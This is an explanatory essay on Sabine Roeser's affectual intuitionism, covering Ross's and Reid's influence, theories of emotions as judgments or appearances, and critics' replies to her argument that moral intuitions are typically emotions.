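# Sabine Roeser's affectual intuitionism in "Moral Emotions and Intuitions" (2011)

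## Ethical intuitionism and the choice between reason and emotion

In *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* (2011), Sabine Roeser argues that there are objective moral truths, and that people typically grasp them through emotions that are also judgments. She calls this position affectual intuitionism. Palgrave Macmillan published the book at the end of November 2010 with a 2011 copyright date, so both years appear in citations. It has two parts, "Intuitions" and "Emotions", with five chapters and an epilogue. The first three chapters cover ethical intuitionism, its varieties and the usual objections to it, the fourth covers emotions, and the fifth sets out Roeser's own theory. At the time, she held posts at the University of Twente and Delft University of Technology. The subject goes back to her 2002 doctoral thesis, *Ethical Intuitions and Emotions*. According to her profile at 4TU, a federation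 of Dutch technical universities, she spent a term of that research studying with the philosopher Jonathan Dancy.

Most answers to the question of how we know right from wrong, Roeser thinks, fall into two camps. Sentimentalists hold that moral experience is emotional, which on her reading makes it subjective. Rationalists hold that it is objective, and conclude that it must be the work of reason alone. The camps disagree about morality but agree about emotion, since both assume that having a feeling cannot be a way of finding out how things are. Anyone who makes that assumption and notices how much feeling goes into moral judgment has to give up objectivity, and anyone who wants to keep objectivity has to explain the feeling away. Roeser rejects the assumption, and points out that many people who study emotions gave it up long ago. She also thinks that rationalism fits badly with moral experience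 as people actually have it, and that relativism is morally objectionable. (Plenty of philosophers who ground morality in feeling would dispute the word "subjective", so the choice is probably starker in her statement of it than in the literature.)

Roeser's alternative combines ethical intuitionism, a theory of moral knowledge, with a theory that emotions are a kind of judgment. The intuitionism comes first because her account of emotions revises it.

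### Beliefs that need no support

Ethical intuitionists hold that there are objective moral truths and that people can know some of them without inferring them from other beliefs. The main argument for this view starts from a regress of justification. Someone asked why an employer was wrong to pay women less for the same work may answer that it was unfair and, if asked why that matters, that all human beings have equal worth. Each answer is another moral belief, which needs its own justification if it is to justify anything. The chain must therefore go on forever, circle back, or stop at a belief that a person can justifiably hold without support from any other belief. Philosophers call such a belief basic, and intuitionists think the chain stops there. The philosopher Ryan Fanselow points out that anyone who gives this answer must explain why these particular beliefs need no support.

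Equal worth is Roeser's example of a stopping point. She uses it in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2020), a reply to three critics of her 2018 book of the same name. She had also used it years earlier in Delta's interview *The right to lead a flourishing life*, where she said, "I can't prove it to you, but it's just so obvious."

In the 2020 replies, Roeser identifies moral intuitions with basic moral beliefs, which she sorts into two kinds. A belief is properly basic if no other moral belief could justify it. It is improperly basic if other beliefs could justify it but it doesn't need their support. Suppose a passer-by believes that she ought to help a blind man who is stuck at a busy crossing. Her belief looks improperly basic because a general duty to relieve distress would support it, but hardly anybody needs to derive it from that duty. This distinction lets Roeser treat judgments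 about particular cases as basic even when a principle covers them. She does not think that basic beliefs are infallible.

### What Roeser takes from Ross

Roeser's intuitionism takes much of its shape from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) concluded that no single feature makes right acts right.

In Ross's example, a man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could help the victims of an accident by missing the appointment. Almost everyone would say that he should help. On Ross's reading, Kant could not agree, because he allowed no exception to the duty of keeping promises for the sake of relieving distress. G. E. Moore could agree because helping would produce more good, and he held that producing good was the only duty. Ross instead holds that the man has two prima facie duties,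 one to keep his word and one to relieve distress. A prima facie duty is one that would settle what he ought to do if nothing else in the situation were morally significant. Here the duty to relieve distress is weightier, so helping is his actual duty. He still has a prima facie duty to keep the promise, and he continues to recognise that duty while breaking the promise.

Moore and Ross agree about what to do at the accident, so showing where they differ takes another case. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who has been promised nothing. If producing good were all that mattered, one ought to break the promise. Ross thinks that on reflection hardly anyone believes this. A utilitarian can reply that he has left out the effects on general trust, which keeping a promise strengthens (add *x* to the 1,000) and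 breaking one weakens (take *y* from the 1,001), and that these outweigh the one extra unit. Ross then raises the good done for B to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*. Breaking the promise now produces 1,000 + *x* + *z* on balance, against 1,000 + *x* for keeping it, so the utilitarian has to recommend breaking it however small *z* is. Ross adds a case in which general trust is not affected, where two men are dying alone together and one has promised the other something. His argument depends on readers' own judgments about such cases, as he openly accepts, because he regards the moral convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics. It will not persuade a reader who feels no reason to keep the promise when breaking it would produce 1,001 units.

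Besides duties of fidelity (promises) and beneficence, Ross lists reparation, gratitude, justice, self-improvement and not injuring others, and he claims no completeness for the list. What he denies is that any master principle ranks them. When they conflict, a person has to study the situation until he forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is most pressing, much as a reader judges the beauty of a whole poem without deducing it from the beauties of its parts. Roeser takes over both the plurality of considerations and the judgment case by case. (Dancy went further, to particularism, the view that particular moral judgments need not derive from general principles.)

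In *The Knowledge of What Is Right*, a lecture in his *Foundations of Ethics*, Ross (1939) argues that people recognize particular duties first and then arrive at general principles by a process he calls intuitive induction. A child sees that she ought to keep this promise, and later that one. Once she can think in general terms, she sees that keeping any promise is prima facie right, because of what a promise is. In ordinary induction, many observed cases make the next one probable. The child's cases give her the occasion to see a necessary connection rather than evidence for it, just as someone who has put two matches beside two others comes to see that two and two must make four.

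Ross uses his example of the blind man at the crossing to reject the view that the passer-by knows she should help this man only because she already knows that people should relieve distress. He gives two reasons. Human beings had to decide how to act in particular situations long before any of them speculated about principles. And when he examines his own attitude, he never finds that he must consult the rule before he can see that an act of kindness is right. He allows that people do infer particular judgments from a principle when they have accepted it on authority, or when it rests on an argument about consequences that they no longer remember, as with the rule that indiscriminate charity is wrong.

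In her 2020 replies, Roeser cites intuitive induction to support her claim that general moral beliefs rest on concrete experiences. Her own addition is that concrete experiences tend to be the more emotional ones. For Ross, the capacity at work throughout is reason. He likens the principles of duty to mathematical axioms, writes that confidence in them involves "the same trust in our reason", and holds that people have no more direct access to what is right than by thinking about it. Feeling has a different role in his 1939 lecture. Ross quotes Aristotle and Joseph Butler on the natural affection of human beings for one another, and suggests that all disinterested action may have developed from parental love. But he says that nobody had any thought of duty at that early stage, and that people came to recognise acts as right only later, with a certain mental maturity. On this account, affection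 moves someone to help a blind man across the road, and the helper recognises by reflection that it was right to do so.

Ross tells people to study a situation until its morally significant features become clear to them, but he says little about what makes a feature stand out as significant. This leaves room for Roeser's view that emotion typically makes it stand out.

### Moral truths and empirical facts

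Ross was a moral realist who thought the moral order was as much a part of the nature of the universe as the structure that geometers describe. Roeser is a non-reductive moral realist. She holds that moral truths are independent of what anyone believes and are not identical with any facts that the sciences describe. She defends this view at length in the 2011 book. In the short version of 2020, she adds that moral truths supervene on empirical ones, which means that there is no moral difference without an empirical difference. If one man was wrong to break a promise and another was not, their cases must also differ in some other way. Perhaps the second man stopped at an accident, or his friend had released him from the promise. The dependence runs one way. A change in the empirical facts can change what is right, but the wrongness of an act affects events only when people recognise it and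 act accordingly.

Ross had a related idea in the 1939 lecture, where he calls rightness a "resultant attribute", one that an act has because it has some other attribute. He contrasts it with what people perceive by the senses. A person can see that a patch is yellow without knowing what makes it yellow, but can see that an act is right only by taking it to be, for instance, the relief of someone's distress. Roeser nevertheless compares moral knowledge with perception, though she grants that the comparison has limits. She says that a person needs empirical knowledge of a situation before perceiving anything moral in it, but this knowledge is not sufficient for moral knowledge. That seems to answer most of Ross's point.

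Supervenience alone does not establish non-reductive realism, however. A philosopher who thought that moral facts are facts about suffering, for example, would also accept supervenience and could easily explain it. Roeser holds that the moral and the empirical are distinct yet never vary independently. It would be good to know why, but in the 2020 replies she asserts the dependence without explaining it.

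### Moral disagreement

If people can know moral truths directly, one might expect them to agree more than they do. In *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, Killoren (2010) calls the debate about the significance of disagreement ancient and still lively. In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch defends a realism that Roeser counts as close to her own. He accepts that if disagreement troubles any version of realism, it is supposed to trouble strong versions like his. Some critics infer from disagreement that there are no moral truths. More modest critics grant that there are moral truths but deny that anyone may rely on an intuition that other thoughtful people do not share.

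Ross accounts for some of this disagreement. Intuitionists can agree that a promise has moral force of its own and still differ widely about how much. Ross concludes that our knowledge of the relative weight of duties is very limited, but notes that people who care only about good results are no better off, since they cannot agree on how to compare virtue with pleasure. Ross's *Summary* (1939), the closing lecture of the same series, sorts the rules of different societies, such as those about marriage, into three kinds. Some are self-evident. Others follow from applying self-evident rules to human nature in general or to the conditions of a particular society, and those that depend on a society's conditions can properly vary from place to place. The rest depend on false or outdated beliefs, and people should drop them.

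That accounts for much moral disagreement, but not for disputes about a basic principle. Roeser argues against relativism at length in a 2005 paper, "Intuitionism, Moral Truth, and Tolerance", and again in the 2011 book, whose third chapter covers typical objections to intuitionism. Her 2020 replies give a shorter answer that also addresses disputes about basic principles. A racist who denies that all human beings have equal worth may argue coherently from that denial. Roeser says that his starting point is wrong, and that others may be unable to argue him out of it, though they might reach him through compassion for the people he looks down on.

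Roeser accepts that people have many viewpoints and that many features of a situation matter morally, but she denies that there are many moral truths in the relativist's sense. Two people who judge a hard case differently may therefore each have noticed something the other missed, and they should deliberate and explore each other's view. She remarks that agreement can be more dangerous than disagreement, because a group that agrees may not notice that it could be wrong.

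This is a fair reply to the critic who denies moral truth, since people can disagree about something and one of them be right. It is a weaker reply to the modest critic. A racist may find his contempt as revealing as his opponent finds compassion, and anyone who prefers compassion must already have some idea which emotions to trust. Roeser responds to a similar worry by saying that the moral truths themselves are the standard, that people approach them with fallible means, and that rationalists are in the same position. The last point is correct, since Ross could only ask a doubter to reflect again, but the problem remains unsolved for both rationalists and Roeser.

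### Nyholm on whether Roeser needs realism

The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2020) raised a different difficulty in *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?*, a commentary on Roeser's 2018 book, which uses affectual intuitionism to defend the place of emotions in judgments about risk. He agrees with her that people should consult their emotions and attend to a wide range of values, but he thinks a short argument is enough to show it. People become clear about what they value through their emotions, and they should use the full range of their values in ethical reasoning, so they should consult their emotions when they reason about ethics. This argument does not require that anyone perceive objective moral aspects of the world.

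Nyholm would leave that further claim optional because it is so controversial. In a survey of PhilPapers users about ten years before he wrote, 56.4% accepted or leaned towards some kind of moral realism, but he thinks most published realists would reject Roeser's version. Ronald Dworkin joked that if people could causally interact with moral properties, there would have to be moral particles, which one might call "morons". Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon and Thomas Nagel hold that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes and add nothing to what exists, and that people reach them by thinking hard and arguing well. Nyholm worries that a sound practical conclusion will look shaky if Roeser rests it on a premise that few philosophers accept, though he does not say she is mistaken.

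Nyholm also anticipates the reply, made in Roeser's 2018 book, that without true answers to moral questions people "might just as well throw dice or appoint a dictator". He answers that serious moral debate presupposes only that one side can have the better argument. Claiming to perceive the wrongness of an opponent's proposal does not settle a dispute.

Roeser concedes the main point, that one can accept her ethical claims and her claims about moral knowledge without her realism, but she thinks realism makes the position stronger. She says that jokes about moral particles are not arguments, and she names Dancy, Terence Cuneo, Russ Shafer-Landau and Enoch as realists whose views are near hers. She sees no conflict with Parfit's denial that moral truths have weighty implications for what exists, since she too thinks that moral truths cause nothing by themselves. She also insists that good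 arguing is not enough. A scientist who reasons impeccably from false data will not reliably reach true conclusions, and neither will a racist who reasons from his denial of equality.

The comparison with false data counts against part of Nyholm's short argument. His premises concern people's own values, and a racist who consulted his emotions and used the full range of his values might only become a more thorough racist. Criticising him requires the idea that some values are mistaken. But Parfit and Scanlon already accept that idea without claiming, as Roeser does, that we perceive moral aspects of the world, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer her realism to theirs. Given her reading of Parfit, it is hard to say how much she and Parfit still disagree about apart from the analogy with perception, and the case for that analogy depends on what kind of state an emotion is.

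## What a moral emotion is, according to Reid and cognitive theories of emotion

Suppose a woman learns that her employer pays one of her colleagues less than a man who does the same work, and she becomes indignant. She judges that the arrangement is unfair. She also has a feeling that is unlike sadness or amusement and may come with a pounding heart. And she is inclined to act, perhaps by complaining to the manager. The judgment, the feeling and the action seem separable. An outside auditor might judge the pay unfair and feel nothing in particular, and another colleague might be just as indignant but keep quiet because he needs the job.

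Roeser's term for the woman's indignation is a felt value judgment, meaning a single state that evaluates the arrangement and feels a certain way, rather than a judgment with a feeling attached. Steinert and Roeser (2020), in *Emotions, values and technology*, list four views of how emotions relate to judgments: emotions are judgments, they result from judgments, judgments result from them, or each partly constitutes the other. They attribute the last view to Roeser's 2011 book. Emotions are tied to motivation because people have them about what they care about, and caring about something disposes people to act. This is only a disposition, so the silent colleague is not a counterexample. The auditor is a harder case, because Roeser has to say that he and the indignant woman are in different states, although both would call the pay unfair.

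Few people doubt that emotions are usually felt and often motivate action, and Tappolet starts from both points in *Foundations of Emotion* (2025). Philosophers disagree about whether an emotion also includes a judgment and, if so, how closely the judgment and the feeling are connected.

### Reid's sentiments

Roeser's historical model is Thomas Reid (1710–1796), a Scottish philosopher and critic of David Hume. She has written papers on his account of moral emotions and edited a collection on his ethics that includes a part on the role of emotions. In his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), Reid argued that to approve of someone morally is to make a judgment that is true or false, not merely to have an agreeable feeling.

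Golub (2019), in *Reid on Moral Sentimentalism*, reconstructs several of Reid's arguments. One is that if approval were only a feeling, calling a man's conduct good would merely report the speaker's agreeable feeling, when the remark is actually about the man. Another is that if morality rested on mere feeling, a change in the human constitution could turn virtue into vice. Golub objects that Reid conflates the view that moral claims express feelings and so are neither true nor false with the view that they are true or false because of people's feelings. Both arguments work better against the second view. Neither counts against a theory on which approval includes a judgment as well as a feeling, so Roeser can accept both and still call approval an emotion.

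In Reid's own account, reason first judges the conduct, then a feeling follows, and the two together make up what he calls a sentiment. He writes that when we approve of a good action, "both the feeling and the esteem depend upon the judgment we form". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid’s Ethics* contrasts this with his account of touch. When someone presses a hand on a table, the sensation of pressure immediately produces the belief that the table is hard, so the feeling is a sign of a quality in the table. Francis Hutcheson, an earlier defender of a moral sense, had given feelings of approval a similar role as signs of benevolence. For Reid, however, the signs of moral qualities are people's behaviour and facial expressions. An observer who perceives these immediately believes, without inference, that one person is kind and another deceitful.

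On this account the woman in the example judges immediately that the pay is unfair, much as an intuitionist would want, but her indignation arrives too late to help her find it out. Roeser recognises this. In her work on Reid she credits him with a cognitive theory of moral emotions, but objects that he gives feelings only a motivational function: they help reason to control selfish passions that would otherwise defeat it. She argues that they also have a role in moral knowledge. (Golub lists her among Reid's interpreters as finding that role in Reid himself, but she has presented it as a correction of him.)

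Interpreters disagree about what Reid's moral sense is, which also affects how much support he gives Roeser. According to the 2018 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Alasdair MacIntyre and John Rawls read him as a rationalist, which fits his belief in necessary and self-evident moral principles. Justin D'Arms reads him as a sentimentalist, since Reid says that sentiments occasion "our first moral conceptions". The entry itself treats his view as a blend of the two. Copenhaver (2011), in *Reid on the moral sense*, rejects both labels and argues that the moral sense is a basic capacity to represent the real moral properties of people and their conduct.

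Roeser's view would fit best with a reading of Reid in which feelings are signs of value, so that indignation indicates unfairness as pressure on the hand indicates hardness. Terence Cuneo's "Signs of Value" (2006) examines the evidential role of feelings in Reid. But the encyclopedia entry, whose earlier version Cuneo wrote, treats behaviour rather than sentiment as the sign. D'Arms's passage offers Roeser a little more, because sentiments might be needed to acquire moral concepts. Even then, a person who already had the concepts could judge without feeling anything.

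Kroeker (2018) joins judgment and feeling more closely in *Reid's Non‐Humean Theory of Moral Motives*, where moral evaluations consist of both judgments and affections. Golub thinks that commentators broadly agree on this. Human nature ensures that the right affections accompany moral judgments, so the whole evaluation is partly affective although the judgment in it is not. This is a precedent for combining the two, but it falls short of Roeser's claim, because on every reading that keeps Reid's order the judgment could have been just as accurate without the affection.

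### Judgments, construals and unitary states

Roeser finds a closer union in recent theories of emotion. All cognitive theories hold that emotions represent the world as being some way, and so can be mistaken. Steinert and Roeser explain this by distinguishing an emotion's particular object from its formal object. The particular object of anger may be a partner, a dog or a computer, but the formal object is always offensiveness, because an angry person takes the thing to be offensive. An emotion fits if its particular object actually has the feature the person takes it to have, so fear of a tiny, harmless dog does not fit. Fit is different from social appropriateness, since laughing at a joke may be morally inappropriate even if the joke is funny.

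In the simplest cognitive theory, held by Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum, an emotion is an evaluative judgment. To be indignant about the pay is to judge that someone has done wrong. This explains how emotions can be mistaken, and why anger at one person usually fades when we learn that somebody else committed the offence. The theory less easily explains the auditor, who calmly makes what looks like the same judgment. It also seems to imply that babies and animals make sophisticated judgments when they are frightened, which they apparently don't.

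Robert Roberts replaces the judgment with a construal, a way of seeing something in light of a concern. If the auditor does not care about the people involved, the unequal pay does not strike him as it strikes the woman. A person can also see something a certain way without believing it is that way, so someone can fear flying without believing it is dangerous.

Zagzebski (2003), in *Emotion and Moral Judgment*, gives the most careful argument for joining the two sides of an emotion. She compares "nauseating" with "rude". Whatever makes someone feel nauseated is nauseating to that person, so she cannot be mistaken about it. She can be mistaken about whether something is rude, because only certain kinds of behaviour are rude, however offended she feels. But "rude" is not purely descriptive like "square", since its meaning has something to do with feeling offended.

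Zagzebski rejects defining rudeness as a descriptive property, such as showing a lack of respect, that causes people to feel offended. She argues that plenty of other things cause offence without being rude, and that the definition does not explain what is special about rudeness. She thinks it leaves out that people feel offended *at* rude behaviour. The behaviour is what the feeling is about as well as what causes it, and nobody can fully describe what is offensive in it without including the feeling. She concludes that to see a remark as rude in this way is already to be in an emotional state, whose cognitive and affective aspects cannot exist apart from each other.

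Zagzebski holds that seeing a person as pitiful is part of pitying her, whereas on the usual view, which Reid shares, someone first recognises a thing as pitiful and then responds with pity. She suspects that indignation works the same way, even though English may have no word for how its object appears, as it has "pitiful" for the object of pity. Because the state is affective, it can move people to act, although the desire it produces is vague. Compassion makes someone want to relieve suffering, but she still needs practical reason to work out how.

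A person who says "that is rude" while feeling offended makes what Zagzebski calls a ground-level judgment. People can later make the same judgment with less feeling, or with none, which she calls thinning. The auditor's judgment would be a thinned version of the kind of judgment the woman makes. People need thinning to reason about absent cases and to communicate, but it also lets them judge that something is wrong without caring. Roeser refers to thinning in her 2020 replies when she says that moral beliefs grow less emotional as they grow more general.

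It is harder to tell how much of this shows that an emotion is a judgment. Zagzebski describes an emotion as a way of perceiving something affectively, and the judgment "that is rude" as an expression of it. Roeser also wants to unite emotion and judgment, but she counts moral intuitions as beliefs, so a typical one has to be both an emotion and a belief. Her account apparently needs more than seeing-as, which is enough for Roberts and Zagzebski.

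### Emotions as appearances

Many philosophers of emotion now think of emotions as more like perceptions than judgments. Kauppinen, in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, agrees with Roeser that moral intuitions are typically emotional and that they can justify beliefs, but denies that they are beliefs. He compares them to a well-known illusion in which two squares of a chequerboard, one of them in shadow, look like different shades of grey. They are the same shade, but still look different to someone who knows this. The way they look attracts a person towards believing that they differ, but is not itself a belief. Similarly, torture may seem wrong to a utilitarian who believes that it is sometimes justified.

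Kauppinen's account of indignation illustrates the alternative. He begins with ordinary anger, in which a person feels that something is offensive. He resents people who drive slowly in good weather, but he doesn't expect everyone else to. When a driver cuts in front of him, he does expect others to share his blame, and is disposed to blame those who don't. The anger and this expectation together make it seem to him that blame is called for. Because the act appears this way through the feeling, he agrees with Zagzebski that one cannot remove the feeling and keep the content. He disagrees with her about judgment, and says that intuitions are better understood as appearances "rather than judgments of any level".

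He also mentions Roeser's 2011 book among earlier attempts to connect intuitions with emotions, and complains that these lacked a systematic examination of the nature of intuitions and a satisfactory explanation of how emotions justify anything. The first complaint seems unfair to a book whose first three chapters are about intuitionism, unless he means intuitions in general, including logical ones. Roeser gave him written comments on the paper.

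In *Moral Experience*, Hutton distinguishes emotional intuitionism, the view that moral experiences consist of emotions, from the view that moral experiences are perceptions. Robert Cowan has examined the perceptual view as "perceptual intuitionism", the view that people get some of their justification for moral beliefs from perceptual experiences with moral content. *Feeling Good* treats intuition as an intellectual seeming and emotion as a separate state, like perception, that can support intuition. In that paper, as in Kauppinen's, neither state is a belief.

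### Fear without a belief in danger

The main reason for treating emotions as appearances rather than judgments is that an emotion can persist against a person's beliefs. Philosophers call such emotions recalcitrant. For example, a passenger may sincerely believe that flying is safe and still be terrified. If her fear were a judgment that she is in danger, she would be judging both that she is in danger and that she isn't.

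People do sometimes contradict themselves, so the example alone does not refute Solomon or Roeser. Kauppinen adds that someone who believes both that the plane is dangerous and that it is not is straightforwardly irrational, whereas the frightened passenger is not irrational in that way. He admits that something is still wrong with her, but not with someone who sees the chequerboard illusion. He explains that reasoning can influence emotions, at least indirectly, but hardly affects how the squares look. The passenger is also very close to contradicting herself, since she would only have to accept her impression that the plane is dangerous.

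Kauppinen also gives a moral example. He is fairly convinced by arguments that giving money to street beggars does them no good, but when he looks at a beggar's weather-worn face in the rain, it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give, and he feels drawn to do so. Roeser's theory seems to imply that he judges both that he ought to give and that he ought not to.

Roeser's published reply is in her 2020 paper with Steinert. They deny that recalcitrance makes a person irrational, and cite Sabine Döring's view that it does so only if the emotion distorts the person's reasoning or actions. They say that the belief may be right and the emotion wrong, the reverse may be true, or both may be right about different things. Someone who believes a new technology is safe but still fears it may be responding to the way the authorities introduced it, or to a concern she cannot yet put into words. Steinert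 and Roeser conclude that people should look for the concern behind a recalcitrant emotion before dismissing it.

That is good advice, and it resolves some apparent conflicts by showing that the emotion and the belief are about different things. It doesn't help with the passenger, whose fear and belief are both about whether the plane will crash. It also doesn't defend the 2011 theory, because the paper says that it can remain neutral on whether emotions contain judgments.

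Roeser could also reply that, as she usually says, intuitions are "paradigmatically" emotions. Perhaps a typical moral emotion is a felt judgment, and a recalcitrant one is an exception, a feeling that the person does not endorse. But the passenger may feel exactly the same fear before and after she learns that flying is safe, even though she no longer believes she is in danger. If so, the belief seems to be an addition to the fear, and the state that combines feeling and cognition is the appearance of danger.

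### Whether an emotion can be basic

A second problem affects perceptual theories too. If somebody asks the woman why she is indignant, she should be able to give a reason, whereas nobody asks for her reasons for seeing the manager across the room. Roeser's moral intuitions are supposed to be basic beliefs, which need no further justification, but an emotion that needs a reason does not seem to be basic in this way.

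The woman has two obvious answers. She might say "because it's unfair". Her indignation then seems to rest on a moral belief, as in Reid's account, and that belief has the role Roeser wanted the emotion to have. Or she might say "because they pay her less for the same work", which expresses an empirical belief.

Roeser's replies to critics can help address both answers, although she does not offer them as a response to this objection. Only other *moral* beliefs count in her definition of a properly basic belief, so the woman's emotion can depend on the facts about pay and still be basic in the moral sense. If the emotion is improperly basic, like the belief about the blind man at the crossing, the woman can also give a moral reason for it, though it did not need one. Zagzebski's theory suggests that when the woman says "because it's unfair", she may be describing how the arrangement appears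 to her in her indignation, rather than an earlier belief that caused the indignation. Zagzebski conjectures that ground-level judgments end the regress of justification, but says that she cannot demonstrate this without a full theory of moral judgment.

If the facts about pay are the reason for the emotion, someone might still wonder what the emotion contributes. Kauppinen (2024), in *How Emotions Grasp Value*, starts from the widely shared thought that an emotional experience can be a kind of intimate contact with value. In his example from *Les Misérables*, an embittered ex-convict steals silver from a bishop who has been kind to him. When the police catch the ex-convict, the bishop lies to protect him, saying the silver was a gift. An onlooker could know all this, and agree that the bishop was merciful, without being moved. If emotions can provide this contact with value, an onlooker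 who is moved grasps something about the mercy that the unmoved onlooker misses, even though both could cite the same facts as their reasons.

The step from the facts to the emotion still needs justification. Another employee might learn the same facts about pay and feel satisfied, so the facts alone do not make a response correct. Kauppinen answers that an appearance justifies a belief unless there is reason to doubt it, and gives special standing to moral feelings that people can share from a common point of view, independent of their own interests. Roeser relies on deliberation with others and further emotional reflection.

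Steffen Steinert, in a commentary on her 2018 book, proposed that moral emotions are evidence for basic moral beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves, which would help with both problems. The woman's indignation would then support her belief that the pay is unfair, but the belief would still be basic because no other belief supports it. The frightened passenger would have some evidence of danger and better evidence of safety, with no contradiction. Roeser replied that she did not see how Steinert was distinguishing intuitions from basic beliefs. But he treats ethical intuitions as the evidence, so she could accept his proposal and still say that intuitions are typically emotions. She would only have to give up the claim that they are beliefs. Some need for reasons would remain, because indignation, unlike eyesight, can be unreasonable, and unreasonable indignation is presumably poor evidence.

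## The argument that moral intuitions are typically emotions, and how it was reviewed

Roeser still has to show why anyone needs indignation to see that unequal pay is unfair, since a calm person who knew the same facts might see it too. Her case starts from moral judgments about particular situations, the subject of the 2011 book's fourth chapter, and from Jonathan Dancy's particularism, most of which she accepts.

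Dancy denies that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one situation must do so everywhere. In one of his examples, a man borrows a book from a friend and then learns that the friend stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book is ordinarily a reason to return it to the lender. Here, Dancy thinks, it is no reason at all, whereas Ross would say that a promise keeps some force even when something weightier overrides it. If Dancy is right, nobody can settle what to do by listing the features of a situation and looking up which way each one counts, because that depends on the other features. (A defender of principles can reply that the real reason was always "I borrowed it from someone entitled to lend it", which does count everywhere.)

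In that chapter, *Particular Intuitions and Emotions* (2011), Roeser calls Dancy's arguments "very attractive" and concludes that a particular moral judgment can be justified in itself, not only by reference to a general one. But she thinks his particularism needs an account of how people make such judgments. She holds that people make them without inference, as intuitions, and need emotions to be sensitive enough to context. She had argued for this combination in a 2006 paper, "A Particularist Epistemology".

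Particularism does leave room for Roeser to supply a theory of moral knowledge. Benedict Smith points out that Dancy defends particularism as a view about what moral reasons are like, and that Dancy himself thought particularists and their opponents could share a theory of moral knowledge. For the same reason, particularism gives Roeser's theory no advantage over others. A rationalist can say that we discern how the features of a case combine through careful reasoning informed by experience. The stolen book even looks like an example of this, since most readers feel little when they see that the loan no longer matters.

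### Three premises and three claims

Roeser gives the most formal version of her argument in her 2018 book. The premises are that reason is objective, that emotions are objective and necessary for moral knowledge, and that ethics is objective. She concludes that ethics is based on emotions, by which she means that ethical insight is based on emotion as a fallible source of moral knowledge. A stronger reading, that moral truths themselves depend on emotions, would be hard to reconcile with her realism.

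This argument doesn't work very well as a deduction. Eyesight and arithmetic are both objective in some sense, but it does not follow that arithmetic is based on eyesight. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the clause about necessity in the second premise, and even that clause supports less than Roeser concludes. Being awake is necessary for doing geometry, but geometry is not based on being awake. The premises are probably better read as a summary of her position relative to rationalists and sentimentalists.

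The support has to come from three claims that Roeser defends separately: moral emotions are necessary for moral knowledge, moral emotions contain moral judgments, and moral intuitions are paradigmatically moral emotions, where both are states of belief. She describes the claims as getting stronger in that order. Madeleine Hayenhjelm, one of the critics she answered in 2020, rightly doubted this ordering. If intuitions are only paradigmatically emotions, there may be exceptions, and an unemotional intuition that amounted to knowledge would show that emotions are not necessary for it. Emotions could also contain moral judgments without being the only way to reach them, so the claim that they are necessary needs separate evidence.

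### Colour vision and mathematical axioms

Roeser explains how an emotion could yield knowledge by comparing it with seeing a colour. With a tomato and the unequal pay as examples, her steps are these:

| Step | Colour vision | Moral emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | People can see colours | People can feel moral emotions |
| Experience | Someone sees the tomato's red | Someone feels indignant about the pay, which is a felt value judgment |
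| Belief | Unless something refutes it, she believes that the tomato is red | Unless something refutes it, she believes that the pay is unfair |
| Knowledge | If the belief is true and justified, and meets any further conditions, she knows it | The same |

The comparison with colour fits awkwardly with Roeser's claim that emotions are beliefs. How a colour looks to someone is distinct from what she believes about it, as the chequerboard illusion shows. If an emotion is already a belief, there is no such distinction between experience and belief in the moral case. Kauppinen's view that emotions are appearances fits the comparison better. The comparison also leaves open what makes the moral belief justified, which is the point in dispute.

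Roeser has also borrowed Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. Roeser thinks that someone who learned moral rules by reason alone would similarly have the rules without understanding them, and that the rules would not help that person weigh considerations in a complicated situation. This is plausible, but Mary can know that ripe tomatoes are red without knowing what red looks like. A person without moral emotions might likewise know that torture is wrong without grasping what is so bad about it. Roeser herself writes of understanding in her 2020 replies, where she discusses Parfit's example that agony is bad and says that we "fully understand its badness" through emotional experiences.

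Her 2018 book also compares intuitions to mathematical axioms, in that people can be justified in accepting them even though nobody can argue for them any further. Steinert (2020), in *Unleashing the Constructive Potential of Emotions*, objects that mathematicians have evidence for axioms. Some of it is intuitive (Kurt Gödel wrote that axioms force themselves on us as true), and some comes from an axiom's usefulness in proving and unifying other results. If a moral intuition were like an axiom, the intuitive evidence for it would have to be another intuition, which is partly why he prefers to treat emotions as evidence for basic beliefs. He adds that mathematical intuition is not emotional, and that if some moral intuitions are not emotional either, it is unclear why the emotional ones should have a special place.

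Roeser replies that the comparison with axioms belongs to the rationalist intuitionism she was describing, and that her own version is modelled on perception. She concedes that there may be purely rational moral intuitions. Steinert had suggested that a theory with one kind of intuition would be simpler, and she answers that parsimony is overrated because moral reality is messy. She gives emotions a special place because, she says, they are specifically suited to picking up fine-grained differences between concrete cases. This is partly a claim about human psychology, which could be tested by studying people who reason well but have lost some of their emotions.

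### Damasio's patients

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described such people in *Descartes' Error* (1994). In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012), Roeser reports that they stopped feeling emotions and lost the ability to make concrete moral judgments. They scored as well as before on IQ tests and still knew in the abstract that one should not lie, steal or kill, but people who had been pleasant became rude and inconsiderate.

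Roeser places the damage in "their amygdala in the prefrontal cortex", and her 2018 book also refers to "amygdala patients". This is a mistake, because the amygdala lies deep in the temporal lobe, and Damasio's best-known patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes. Greene and Haidt (2002) describe his patients this way, and *The Interplay of Emotion and Reason*, in a neuroscience textbook, lists patients with amygdala damage as a separate group. The textbook attributes similar problems with emotion and advantageous decision-making to both groups, so the mistake does not by itself undermine the argument. But the injuries are not interchangeable. In the lesion study *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Decision Making for Risky Gains and Losses*, amygdala damage impaired decisions about possible gains but not possible losses,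 while ventromedial damage impaired both.

Roeser also overstates the emotional loss. Ventromedial patients mainly fail to respond to complex situations, for instance with embarrassment, and can still get angry.

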